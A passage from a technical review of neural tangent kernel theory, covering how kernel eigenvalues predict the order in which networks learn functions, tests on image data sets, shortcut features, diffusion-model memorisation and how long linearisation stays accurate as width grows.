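When the variances average 1, expanding the infinite-width kernel of the two-layer ReLU network without biases gives c₁ = 0.5/d, c₂ = 0.477/d² and c₃ = 0. The total variance is then d, so γⱼ/d is the share of the variance along direction j. A linear function of direction j has an eigenvalue of 0.5 times this share, and the square of that direction has an eigenvalue of 0.477 times the share squared. The zero value of c₃ is another sign that this network cannot learn odd functions above the first degree.

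If the strongest direction has 10% of the variance, the network therefore learns its square before the linear function of any direction with less than about 0.95% of the variance. At most about a hundred directions can have more than that, so in a set of images with 3,072 pixel values, the network would learn the square before nearly all of the linear functions. This would not happen with erf, for which c₂ is zero.

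When all the variances are equal, the eigenvalues for functions of different degrees do not overlap. Wortsman and Loureiro show how this separation breaks down when the j-th variance is proportional to 1/j^α. As α increases from zero, the gaps between the eigenvalues of successive degrees close, starting with the highest degrees. Once α exceeds 1/2, even the linear and quadratic eigenvalues overlap.

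### Tests on images

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on three image collections. CIFAR-5m contains more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-32 contains ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. For each collection, they calculated the kernel matrix on a sample and compared its eigenvalues and eigenvectors with the predicted ones.

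The researchers grouped modes with similar eigenvalues and measured how much each predicted group overlapped with each actual one. Comparing individual modes would have been misleading, because a small disturbance can rotate eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues into each other without much effect on learning. The predicted eigenvalues and groups both matched the actual ones well. Most discrepancies were among the smallest eigenvalues, where the limited sample distorted the measured values.

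The three tests used different kernels, and two used modified images. A Gaussian kernel matched the formula on unmodified CIFAR-5m. The test on SVHN used the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/σ). Only the test on ImageNet-32 used a neural tangent kernel, that of a ReLU network with a bias variance three times its weight variance. For SVHN and ImageNet-32, the researchers partly whitened the images and rescaled each one to the same length. The neural tangent kernel result is therefore good evidence about inputs prepared this way, but weaker evidence about raw photographs.

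They also predicted the test error of kernel regression at different sample sizes. This requires knowing how much of the target lies along each mode, which they estimated from 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 Hermite polynomials. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so averaging each one's product with the labels counts some of the target twice. They corrected this by applying the Gram–Schmidt process to the polynomials' values on the sample. The predicted curves then matched the measured ones for targets such as vehicles against animals. Assuming equal variances in all directions gave a poor prediction.

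### When the formula fails

The formula requires the level coefficients to fall quickly. On artificial Gaussian data whose largest variance was about 0.83, it failed once the Gaussian kernel's width fell to about 1. At that width, c₂γ₁ is no longer much smaller than c₁, so the Gram–Schmidt argument does not apply. The coefficients of ReLU kernels eventually grow faster than any power of the degree, so the predicted eigenvalues fall at first and then rise without limit. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by ignoring polynomials above a cutoff degree between 5 and 10.

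For some kernels, the formula also needs data with a high effective dimension D, so that a few directions don't dominate. It uses the kernel's values only for inputs of one length, but for Gaussian data the squared length typically varies by a fraction √(2/D) of its mean, which is 32% for D = 20 and 22% for D = 40. An effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, while the ReLU kernel was particularly sensitive to low effective dimension. The formula worked for the Gaussian kernel even at low effective dimension because, unlike the other two, this kernel is smooth where its two inputs coincide.

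The last requirement is that the data be "Gaussian enough", which Karkada and colleagues do not define precisely. They plotted the distributions of the first four principal coordinates in four data sets. The distributions were fairly close to Gaussian for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN, still less for MNIST (handwritten digits) and not at all close for a table of mushroom characteristics. The formula's accuracy declined in the same order, although the predicted trend was still roughly visible for the mushroom data.

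The Gram–Schmidt derivation explains why the shape of the distribution matters. If z is symmetric around zero and its fourth power averages M, the eigenvalue of its square is approximately

c₂γ²(M − 1)/2

For a Gaussian variable, M is 3 and the eigenvalue is c₂γ². For a variable spread evenly over an interval, M is 1.8 and the eigenvalue is 40% as large. In the three-direction example, the eigenvalue for the square of the strongest direction would fall from 0.8 to 0.32. If z takes only the values 1 and −1, its square is always 1 and the quadratic mode does not exist. Coordinates built from a few categories, as in the mushroom table, can come close to this two-valued case. A principal coordinate of varied photographs combines many pixels, which probably helps make its distribution bell-shaped.

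### Training time and sample size

Most of these tests train every model to completion and compare how many examples each function needs before it becomes learnable. This ordering is distinct from the order in which a network learns functions during training, although both depend on the same eigenvalues. After training for time t under a fixed kernel, a network has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a mode with eigenvalue λ. Fully trained kernel regression on n examples learns a share of approximately λ/(λ + τ), where the threshold τ falls as n grows.

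Without regularisation, the shares of all the modes add up to n. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, interpret this as a competition among the modes. Each mode goes from unlearned to learned more gradually as sample size increases than it does as training time increases. When one mode is half learned, a mode with ten times its eigenvalue is 99.9% learned in the training-time case but only 91% learned in the sample-size case.

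More training cannot make up for too few examples. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, proved this for inputs distributed uniformly on a high-dimensional sphere. If the training time t lies between d^j and d^(j+1), where d is the input dimension, and the number of examples n lies between d^s and d^(s+1), the model's predictions on new inputs are close to the best polynomial fit whose degree is the smaller of j and s. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, for example, the model should fit its training targets almost perfectly, including any noise and nonlinear parts, once t is well above 1,000. On new inputs it would still behave like the best linear fit, however long training continued. With unlimited data, it would also learn the quadratic part once t was well above 10,000.

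A kernel that trains faster can generalise worse. Ghosh and colleagues compared an ordinary dot-product kernel with one that averages over all cyclic shifts of the input's coordinates, using target functions that these shifts leave unchanged. The averaged kernel needed about d times fewer examples to learn a polynomial of a given degree, but took longer to fit its training set.

Learning can take far fewer examples when the variances are unequal. Rizzi and colleagues study d-dimensional Gaussian data in which the j-th variance is proportional to 1/j^α, with α below 1. If the target is concentrated in the strongest directions, learning its degree-ℓ part takes about d^(ℓ(1−α)) examples, compared with d^ℓ when the variances are equal. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the quadratic part takes roughly 1,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

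Karkada and colleagues measured training time more directly by training ReLU networks on individual Hermite polynomials. They drew new Gaussian inputs at every step, so a shortage of examples could not limit learning. In the lazy regime, the time to reach a small error was inversely proportional to the predicted eigenvalue, as a fixed kernel implies. Networks in the feature-learning regime learned the polynomials in the same order, but their training times differed less.

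## Checking the predicted order against trained networks

The initial kernel predicts how fast a network learns each mode, so the direct test is to train the network and measure how fast the error in each mode shrinks. Most published experiments test a looser prediction, such as whether networks learn roughly linear functions before complicated ones. The kernel usually predicts this order, but other explanations do too.

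### How to run the check

Choose a few thousand training examples, compute K₀ on them, and find the eigenvectors vₖ and eigenvalues λₖ of H. Then train the network on the same examples and save its outputs at many checkpoints, closely spaced at first. At each checkpoint, project the residuals onto the eigenvectors:

cₖ(t) = vₖ·r(t)

Under a fixed kernel, log |cₖ| falls linearly with training time, with slope −ηλₖ. Plotting measured slopes against predicted ones tests the rates as well as the order. The function k(x)·vₖ/(nλₖ) extends each eigenvector to inputs outside the sample.

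Slopes are more reliable than the time at which an error falls below some threshold, because that time also depends on the initial error. Suppose one part of the residual starts at 1 with an eigenvalue of 1, and another starts at 0.01 with an eigenvalue of 0.1. With η = 1, they fall below 0.005 after about 5.3 and 6.9 units of time, although their decay rates differ by a factor of ten.

Many of the experiments below use cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, the residual becomes y − p, where y is 0 or 1 and p is the probability the network gives to class 1. While every p is near ½, p(1 − p) is about ¼, so the parts of this residual shrink in the same order as under squared loss, but at a quarter of the rate. Later, p(1 − p) differs between examples, and the parts no longer shrink independently.

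Shuffling the labels is a useful control because it leaves the inputs, and therefore every λₖ, unchanged. The total loss should fall more slowly, but each component of the loss should keep its slope. If the slopes change, the labels are probably affecting the kernel itself. Another control is to double the inputs along one principal direction, which under the dot-product kernel quadruples that direction's rate and leaves the other rates unchanged.

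Class frequency also needs a control. Rubruck and colleagues found that networks often move towards the average target first. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a network can be 90% accurate before it has learned anything about the inputs. Balancing the classes, or reporting the constant part of the residual separately, keeps this effect from being mistaken for early learning of a feature.

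### True, random and worst-case labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compared training speed with the infinite-width kernel's predictions. They trained the first layer of ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units to separate two classes of images, either handwritten digits or CIFAR photographs. Each task had 10,000 training images, scaled to length 1, with targets of 1 and −1. The initial weights were very small, so the initial output was close to zero. Their small size doesn't change the first layer's kernel, because shrinking a ReLU unit's weights doesn't change which inputs activate it.

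They proved that the training loss of a wide enough network stays close to what this fixed kernel predicts, so labels that lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors should be quick to fit. On both data sets the true labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, while random labels lay almost equally along all of them. With 10,000 random labels, the leading 100 eigenvectors account for an average of 1% of the labels' sum of squares. The networks fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, as predicted.

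Arora and colleagues also trained on labels taken from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and training was slow, again as predicted. This is the most convincing part of the experiment because identifying these particular labels in advance requires the kernel, whereas label noise could explain why random labels take longer than true ones.

The experiment tests the initial kernel in its infinite-width form, but it compares whole loss curves, so it could miss errors in the rates of individual parts. It also falls far outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a width of at least order n⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 examples, and the required width grows as the initial weights shrink.

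### A linear function first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits of information that a classifier's answers provide about the true labels. They took this number for the network and subtracted the bits that its answers still provide once the linear classifier's answers are known. The remainder is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains. Two accurate classifiers overlap even if their errors are unrelated, so they also calculated the network's overlap with a "null" classifier that was as accurate as the linear one but made its errors at random.

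The experiments used convolutional networks on three image tasks and a two-layer network on an artificial task, where the label is the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x) for Gaussian inputs. The table gives the shares explained when each network first matched the linear classifier's performance.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by null classifier |
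|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| First or last five CIFAR-10 classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Artificial sinusoid | 80% | 74% | 27% |

(The paper's main text attaches the pair 80% and 31% to the third task, but a null classifier that is right only 58% of the time could not explain as much as 31%.)

The digits are weaker evidence than the network's success suggests, because the null classifier already explains half of that success. The third task has the largest gap, but many linear classifiers do about equally well on it, so Nakkiran and colleagues fitted one to the network's answers. They measured the agreement on separate test images, so the fitting alone does not explain it. However, nobody could have identified that classifier before the network was trained.

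After this phase, the networks kept improving while retaining the linear part. To study the later phase, the researchers compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The smaller networks explained 68%, 72% and 72% of the 18-layer network's success at the corresponding times, compared with 20%, 31% and 40% for null classifiers. This comparison defines simplicity by the number of layers, not by kernel eigenvalues.

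These experiments do not test the initial kernel, because the researchers did not compute one. The researchers also treated the linear classifier as a single object, so their results cannot show which principal direction the network learns first. In the artificial task, all directions have equal variance, so something other than variance must cause the linear phase. The kernel could explain it, since its eigenvalues usually fall as the degree of the polynomial rises, but so could any theory in which networks learn simple functions first. Hu and colleagues' test on cats and horses was more specific because they derived their linear model from the initial kernel.

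### Principal directions and the order of examples

To test the variance ordering, Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten five-layer linear networks of width 1,024 on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs and tracked the coefficients along the principal directions. Coefficients along high-variance directions were the first to approach their best values and to agree across the ten random initialisations. This order disappeared when they whitened the images.

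The initial kernel of a wide linear network is a multiple of the dot-product kernel, so this experiment comes close to testing the initial kernel. The agreement is encouraging because it held even though the networks were narrower than the 3,072-dimensional image inputs and the researchers trained them with cross-entropy and SGD, whereas the theory assumes squared loss and full-batch gradient descent.

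For nonlinear networks, they measured the order in which examples are learned. An example's accessibility is the fraction of networks in a collection that classify it correctly, averaged over training. Accessibility scores from convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85 with those from linear networks and −0.93 with the critical principal component, which is the number of leading directions a linear classifier needs to classify the example correctly. These correlations are high, but a typical-looking cat could score well on every measure for reasons other than variance.

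Researchers trained 100 convolutional networks on five classes of small mammals, then tested them on images reduced to their leading principal directions. Accuracy on images with 1 or 10 directions peaked after a few passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on images with 100 or 1,000 directions kept rising. The networks seem to have relied on the strongest directions early and added others later.

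In the other, they changed the labels of two classes so that a linear function of the leading P directions separated them perfectly. They did this once starting from the true labels and once from shuffled ones. For P = 500, the new labels had correlations of 0.82 and 0.06 with the original ones. In both cases the networks learned faster with P = 10 than with 50, and faster with 50 than with 500. It made little difference whether the labels meant anything to a person. However, lowering P both reduces the number of directions and raises their average variance, so either could explain the faster learning. Comparing ten high-variance directions with ten low-variance ones would separate the two explanations.

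Hacohen and Weinshall trained two collections of ten deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the order in which each collection learned the examples. On whitened images, the correlation between the two orders fell by about half for the fastest-learned fifth of examples, but much less over all the examples. Variance therefore explains part of the agreement between networks, but something else must also contribute, especially later in training.

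One candidate is the arrangement of the classes. An example surrounded by others of its own class needs a simpler boundary. On the small mammals, the share of an example's neighbours in the same class correlated with accessibility at 0.46 when neighbours were defined by raw pixels, and at 0.85 when they were defined by the networks' last hidden layer. On a larger set of ImageNet photographs, the raw-pixel correlation disappeared. The neighbourhoods that matter may therefore form during training, in which case the initial kernel would not reveal them.

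Wadia and colleagues also trained networks on whitened images, and measured training speed and test error. With large training sets, three-layer networks needed about a hundred times fewer passes to reach a given training accuracy on whitened CIFAR-10 than on the original images, as one would expect from removing the slow directions. Their accuracy on new images was about 20 percentage points lower, even at the largest sample sizes. These results agree with the covariance equation but do not test the order of learning it predicts.

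They also found that learning the strongest directions first isn't always best. On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, they used an optimiser that partly evens out the rates at which a network learns different directions, mainly those where the loss curves most steeply. At an intermediate setting, this optimiser trained the network faster than gradient descent and reached a lower test loss.

### Means and covariances before finer statistics

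We can also describe the early phase by which statistics of the data a network uses. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made three artificial copies of CIFAR-10. In the crudest copy, they drew the images of each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real class. These images look like coloured noise. The other two copies came from image generators and kept progressively more fine structure.

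They trained an 18-layer network on each copy, starting from the same initial parameters, and tested it on real photographs. For about 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian copy was as accurate as one trained on real photographs. With the two better copies, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps respectively. The network trained on real photographs therefore gained no measurable accuracy in its first 50 steps from anything beyond means and covariances.

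The initial kernel may explain this result, although the experiment does not test the kernel. If the outputs start at zero, the first change in the output at x is proportional to the average of yᵢK₀(x, xᵢ). When the kernel is a polynomial in the dot product, its degree-ℓ term contributes averages of the target times products of ℓ input coordinates. The Gaussian copy preserves these averages up to degree two, so the first change in the outputs would differ only through the kernel's cubic and higher terms, which are usually small in high dimensions.

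The match does not show that the network was still linear, because the Gaussian copy keeps a separate covariance for each class and a network could learn quadratic functions from it. Equal accuracy also does not guarantee the same answers on individual images.

Refinetti and colleagues worked out the stages for a single sigmoid unit with two equally common classes. Its weights first turned towards the difference between the class means. With targets of 1 and −1, this difference is 2b, so the covariance equation predicts this first stage. The weights then turned towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class is widely spread. For centred inputs, this is the direction of the least-squares solution, which the covariance equation converges to.

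Suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the variances within each class are 9 and 1. The difference in means weights both coordinates equally, while Fisher's discriminant gives the second coordinate nine times the weight of the first. So a unit can begin by weighting the noisier coordinate as heavily as the cleaner one and correct this later. The sigmoid unit then used fourth-order statistics to move closer to the best boundary, a final stage that a linear model trained on squared loss does not have.

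### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as a watery background in photographs of waterbirds. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) propose that networks learn shortcuts early because these features lie along the kernel's leading modes.

Their theory uses the dot-product kernel and data in clusters. Let cluster k contain a share πₖ of the examples and have mean μₖ, and let σ² be the average variance within clusters along each direction. The eigenvalues are then those of

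π₁μ₁μ₁ᵀ + π₂μ₂μ₂ᵀ + … + σ²I

Suppose two clusters have means of length 1 at right angles to each other, contain 95% and 5% of the examples, and have within-cluster variance σ² = 0.05. The eigenvalues are 1.00 and 0.10, so the network learns the common cluster's direction ten times faster. Class frequency acts through the kernel's eigenvalues here, so it is not a separate explanation.

The imbalance can also remain after training. For clusters with opposite labels, the fully trained coefficients have magnitudes πₖ/(πₖ + σ²), or 0.95 and 0.5 in the example. If σ² were 0.001, they would be almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. More training would therefore correct the early preference when the clusters are tight, but not when they are widely spread.

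Lim and colleagues tested the idea with Patched-MNIST, in which the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones have a small patch in one corner. In the test set, half of each group have it. The researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network and measured the "availability" of each labelling g, a list of 1s and −1s:

availability = gᵀKg / (n × Frobenius norm of K)

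Availability is large if the labels lie along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. After 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy loss, labels based on the patch had an availability 0.016 higher than the true labels, with a reported spread of 0.006 over five runs. When colour replaced the patch, the difference was 0.098. In both tasks, the networks' test predictions matched the shortcut better than the true labels early in training, but not later.

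The researchers also varied the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels and found that its availability rose with its size. If the patch pixels are 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise, the variance along the patch direction rises from 0.25 to 12.25. Varying the size is a useful test because it changes the variance without changing how often the patch appears or how well it predicts the labels.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blonde hair. After seeing from its test answers that the trained network usually missed blonde men, Lim and colleagues chose "blonde and a woman" as the shortcut label. This label agrees with the true one on 99.1% of the images, so the two would differ on only four or five images in the samples of 500 used to compute availability. Availability differed by 0.020 between the two labels, with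 a spread of 0.016.

The evidence may also be circular, because the study computed the kernel during training, when it may already have adapted to what the network was learning, and chose the label from what the network had learned. The 18-layer network had already been trained on ImageNet, so even its starting kernel was not that of a randomly initialised network. The study supports a link between shortcuts and the kernel's leading modes, but it only partly tests whether the initial kernel predicts the shortcuts.

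### When a low-variance feature comes first

Architecture can reverse the learning order that variance alone would predict. For example, if a linear convolutional network's filter wraps around the edges of the image and its output is the average over all positions, that output depends only on the image's average brightness, however large the filter. When the difference in brightness between the left and right halves varies a lot across images but average brightness varies only a little, the network still learns from average brightness and can never learn the left–right difference. The initial kernel correctly predicts this, unlike the pixel covariance alone.

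Earlier training can have a similar effect. Lim and colleagues trained networks to separate cats from dogs when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network starting from random parameters relied on darkness. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal, and its kernel favoured the true labels throughout. Darkness probably accounts for more pixel variance than the animal's shape does, so the pretrained network seems to have learned the lower-variance feature first. The kernel at the start of the new task would predict the learning order better here than the pixel covariance would.

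They also found a case that availability might not explain. They shrank the birds in the waterbird photographs by 40% and trained a network from random parameters. Its test answers eventually matched the background better than the true type of bird, but early in training it learned the background label more slowly than the true bird label, even though the background filled most of each picture. It learned a combined label, "waterbird on water", faster than either, and features that overlap this much are hard to rank separately.

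In other cases the initial kernel gives the wrong order. Hacohen and Weinshall contrast their result with earlier analyses of two-layer linear networks in which the input–target covariance controls the order. Suppose such a network starts from tiny weights and has two outputs. One target is 0.1 times a coordinate of variance 4, and the other equals an independent coordinate of variance 1. A fixed dot-product kernel would fit the first target four times faster. In the two-layer network, the fit to each target initially grows at a rate proportional to its input–target covariance, which is 0.4 for the first and 1 for the second, so the network learns the lower-variance coordinate first.

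A network can also learn parts of a target at different times when the data has equal variance in every direction. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) studies targets that depend on only a few coordinates of such data. It conjectures that learning time depends on the target's "leap", roughly the largest number of new coordinates the network must discover at once. A target built up one coordinate at a time can be much easier than one that needs several together, even if both contain polynomials of the same degree. The network learns such a target in stages, with long plateaus between them. With a fixed kernel, an early stage cannot speed up a later one.

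### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They train on real images, each shown many times with different noise added. They usually learn to produce new images long before they begin to reproduce their training images. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains this delay with the kernel's eigenvalues.

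Suppose there are n images with s noisy copies of each. The kernel matrix has a row for every copy, and copies of the same image are much more similar to one another than to the rest. For a wide network and data of high dimension d, with n much larger than d, the researchers derive two groups of eigenvalues that matter for learning. Eigenvalues in the first group are proportional to ns/d times the variance of the noisy images along a principal direction, so the model learns the general structure of the data in order of variance, largest first. Eigenvalues in the second group are proportional to s and do not grow with n. Their eigenvectors separate noisy copies of the same image, and fitting them leads to memorisation.

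The time to learn a mode is proportional to ns/d divided by its eigenvalue. It is therefore independent of n for the first group and proportional to n/d for the second. Doubling the number of images doubles the time before memorisation but does not change the time to learn the general structure.

Urfin and colleagues tested this on greyscale CelebA faces shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They first used the infinite-width kernel of a convolutional network, keeping only its leading r modes as a substitute for stopping training early. With 3,072 images and eight noisy copies of each, a small r gave blurry faces, intermediate values gave new faces, and keeping all 24,576 modes reproduced the training images. Memorisation began at an r proportional to the number of images, but plausible faces appeared at nearly the same r however many images were used.

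The first group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the predicted d (1,024 here). The researchers attribute this to the very unequal variances of natural images, which their simplest theory does not capture.

This part of the study tests the modes of a fixed kernel and involves no trained network, so the study also trained a U-Net, the convolutional architecture common in diffusion models, on 256 faces. At initialisation, its empirical kernel had the predicted gap after about 256 eigenvalues. The eigenvalues changed during training, but the gap remained while the share of generated images that copied a training face rose from 0% to 86%.

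The researchers then added a penalty on large parameters, setting its strength to the 256th eigenvalue so that it mainly slowed the modes below the gap. Over 10,000 steps, the network generated no memorised images, whereas about half were memorised without the penalty. Its test loss was no worse. This is good evidence that the small-eigenvalue modes are involved in memorisation, but less direct evidence about the initial kernel, because the researchers recomputed the eigenvalue during training. The eigenvectors could also have rotated while the gap stayed in place. Projecting the U-Net's residuals onto the initial kernel's eigenvectors would show whether they did.

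## Measuring how long the initial kernel stays accurate

The initial kernel's predictions start out exact and get worse as training changes the gradients. Training a network alongside its linearised version and recording when their outputs diverge is the most direct way to measure how long the predictions stay useful. The outputs usually diverge later in wider networks, and sooner with large learning rates, large data sets and large outputs.

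### Training the two models side by side

Both models start from the same parameters θ₀ and use the same learning rate and the same batches in the same order, so the linearisation is the only difference between them. One forward-mode pass computes the linearised output without storing any gradients. At closely spaced checkpoints, the experimenter records two quantities:

output error = |f − f_lin| / |f − f₀|

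kernel drift = |K_t − K₀| / |K₀|

In the first, f, f_lin and f₀ are vectors of outputs on a set of inputs, and the bars denote length. In the second, K_t is the kernel matrix on a few hundred inputs after t steps, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm. Dividing by the distance the outputs have moved matters because two models that have barely trained agree almost perfectly.

The experiment needs several widths and several random initialisations at each width. It also needs a tolerance fixed in advance, such as an output error of 10%, because two curves can look close or far apart depending on the plot's scale. The result is the first checkpoint at which the error exceeds the tolerance. If the network has half learned a mode well before then, the predicted timetable for that mode is probably reliable.

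The kernel can change a lot while the linearised network's output stays close to the full network's. For example, when the two-parameter network f(x) = a·w·x from earlier starts at a = w = 1 and is trained in continuous time on the single input 1 with target 2, the kernel on that input doubles from 2 to 4. The linearised network learns more slowly, but the gap between the two outputs peaks at only 0.135, at ηt = 0.61, and then closes because both networks reach the target. Agreement on the training inputs at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that the linearisation was accurate. Comparing outputs at intermediate checkpoints and on new inputs is a better test.

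A check that takes less compute can be done before training. For a planned parameter step Δθ, the first term that the linearisation leaves out is half the second derivative of the output along Δθ, which a second, nested forward-mode pass computes. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, the first-order change was 0.4 and this term is 0.02, which is the whole error. *Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective on Parameter-Space Symmetries* (Shem-Ur, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model stays close to its linearisation for any fixed number of steps if and only if all products like this one, between the first derivatives and the higher ones, are small at initialisation.

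### Why drift shrinks with width

A linear network with m hidden units shows where the dependence on width comes from:

f(x) = (1/√m) (a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ) x

Each aⱼ and wⱼ is a standard normal draw, x is a single number, and the only training input is x = 1. The kernel K on that input is the average of aⱼ² + wⱼ² over the units, which is about 2. Training moves each parameter by an amount of order 1/√m. The resulting change in aⱼ² + wⱼ² is proportional to aⱼwⱼ, which is positive for about half the units and negative for the rest. If every unit's change had the same sign, the kernel would drift by an amount of order 1/√m. Because most of the changes cancel, the drift is of order 1/m. In continuous time the exact relation, for any loss, is

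K² = K₀² + 4(f² − f₀²)/m

where f is the output on the training input. If m = 100 and the output rises from 0 to 1, the kernel rises from 2 to 2.01, a drift of 0.5%.

The randomness of the initial kernel is a larger source of error than the drift. The standard deviation of K₀ across random draws is 2/√m, or 10% of its mean at m = 100. At that width, replacing the actual K₀ with the infinite-width value of 2 typically causes an error 20 times larger than ignoring the drift does, and at m = 10,000 it is 200 times larger. Lee and colleagues give the same explanation for their finding that the empirical kernel predicts the training of finite networks better than the infinite-width kernel.

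The infinite-width kernel is better suited to predicting averages over many networks. Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks of width 8,192 from different random parameters, and the mean and variance of the networks' outputs followed the kernel's predictions throughout training.

In deep networks, even the average initial kernel differs slightly from its infinite-width limit. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, derive layer-by-layer formulas for the leading part of this difference, which is proportional to 1/m. They tested the corrected kernel against averages over 100,000 random networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and found it accurate from a width of about 20. For ReLU networks, the average kernel between an input and itself needs no correction at any width. The corrections improve predictions about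 a typical untrained network, but for a particular network the random variation of order 1/√m is usually larger, and only the empirical kernel includes it.

### A guarantee for the whole of training

Lee and colleagues proved that a wide enough network stays close to its linearisation from the first step to the last. Their theorem concerns fully connected networks whose hidden layers all have width m, trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared loss. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width version of H. If λ_min is positive and

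η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max)

then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the gap in outputs on any input of length at most 1 never exceeds a constant times 1/√m. The absolute kernel drift on the training set obeys a bound of the same form.

The limit on η is slightly below 2/λ_max, above which the linearised network becomes unstable. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, these limits are 2 and 2.22 respectively. At η = 2, each step multiplies the two parts of the residual by −0.8 and 0.8, so both parts shrink at the same rate.

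The kernel stays nearly constant only if the parameters move little, and the parameters move little only if the residual shrinks quickly, which in turn depends on the kernel. Lee and colleagues resolve this circularity in their proof by using induction. While the parameters remain within a certain distance of θ₀, the residual shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. The step lengths are therefore bounded by a geometric series, and for large m their total is too small to take the parameters outside that distance.

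The second part of the proof bounds the gap between the two models. This gap grows at a rate of at most the kernel drift times the residual, plus a term for the existing gap. Because the residual decays exponentially, the accumulated gap is at most a constant times the largest drift.

The constants depend on the depth, the data and the variance of the initial weights, so the theorem does not give a usable width for a particular network. One step of the proof requires a width that grows as 1/λ_min⁴ if everything else is fixed. Halving the smallest eigenvalue, for instance by adding a near-copy of a training input, would multiply that width by 16. The smallest eigenvalue matters because the theorem covers all of training, including the slowest part, which is not needed to predict what a network learns first.

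Like the 2018 theorem, this one excludes the ReLU. Lee and colleagues still used ReLU networks in several experiments, and those networks behaved as the theorem would predict.

### What Lee and colleagues measured

They measured drift in the kernel by training networks with three hidden ReLU layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The kernel's relative change was closer to 1/m than to the guaranteed upper bound of 1/√m, which fits the cancellation described above.

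They then trained a network with five hidden ReLU layers of width 2,048 on 256 CIFAR-10 photographs of horses and planes. The linearised network closely predicted the real network's outputs on individual images, the movements of its individual weights, and its training and test losses. This is stronger evidence than a match in average loss alone, but each hidden layer had eight times as many units as there were training images.

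The most realistic test used a wide residual network, a convolutional architecture in which some connections skip over layers. The network had 1,024 channels in every layer and was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with momentum, squared loss and batches of eight. Its losses, accuracies and outputs on individual images again stayed close to those of the linearised version.

However, Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) point out in *Taylorized Training* that this network reached a test accuracy of only about 70%, and the linearised model about 65%, while networks with ordinary settings can exceed 90%. The NTK parameterisation keeps the weights close to their initial values, which improves the agreement between the network and its linearised model but may also have reduced the network's accuracy. The experiment shows that linearisation can be accurate for a large network on a full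 data set, but not that it describes networks trained to perform as well as possible.

### Expansions in powers of one over width

A more systematic approach writes the trained network's output as

f(x) at time t = f⁽⁰⁾(x) + f⁽¹⁾(x)/m + …

where f⁽⁰⁾ is the linearised solution and f⁽¹⁾ is the first correction. Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, extend this expansion from fully connected to convolutional networks, with the number of channels as the width. It implies that the average kernel drift and the average difference in test loss should both fall as 1/m. The argument rests on a rule for how averages over random parameters scale with width. They prove this rule for deep linear networks and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity, and conjecture it for the rest.

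Their experiments mostly support the conjecture. For networks with one or three hidden layers, they fitted the kernel's initial rate of change to 1/m^α and found values of α between 0.96 and 1.08. They then trained such networks until they correctly classified 20 handwritten digits and measured the total drift. Here α ranged more widely, from 0.71 to 1.15, and the lowest value came from a network with max-pooling, for which they have no proof. The fitted α moved closer to 1 when they left out the narrower networks, so extrapolating from small widths could give the wrong rate.

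A different kind of expansion keeps the width fixed and adds terms in the parameters. Bai and colleagues replaced the network with its expansion around θ₀ up to order k in θ − θ₀. Setting k = 1 gives the linearised network, while with k = 2 the gradients can change as the parameters move, so the kernel is no longer fixed. For a two-layer network with a smooth nonlinearity and a fixed training time, they proved that the approximation error falls at least as fast as 1/m^(k/2) as the width m grows.

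They tested these expansions on CIFAR-10 under ordinary conditions, with the standard parameterisation, cross-entropy loss and a large initial learning rate. All the models started from the same parameters and trained on the same batches, with the same random changes to the images. The table gives the final test accuracies.

| Architecture | Linearised (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Full network |
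|---|---|---|---|---|---|
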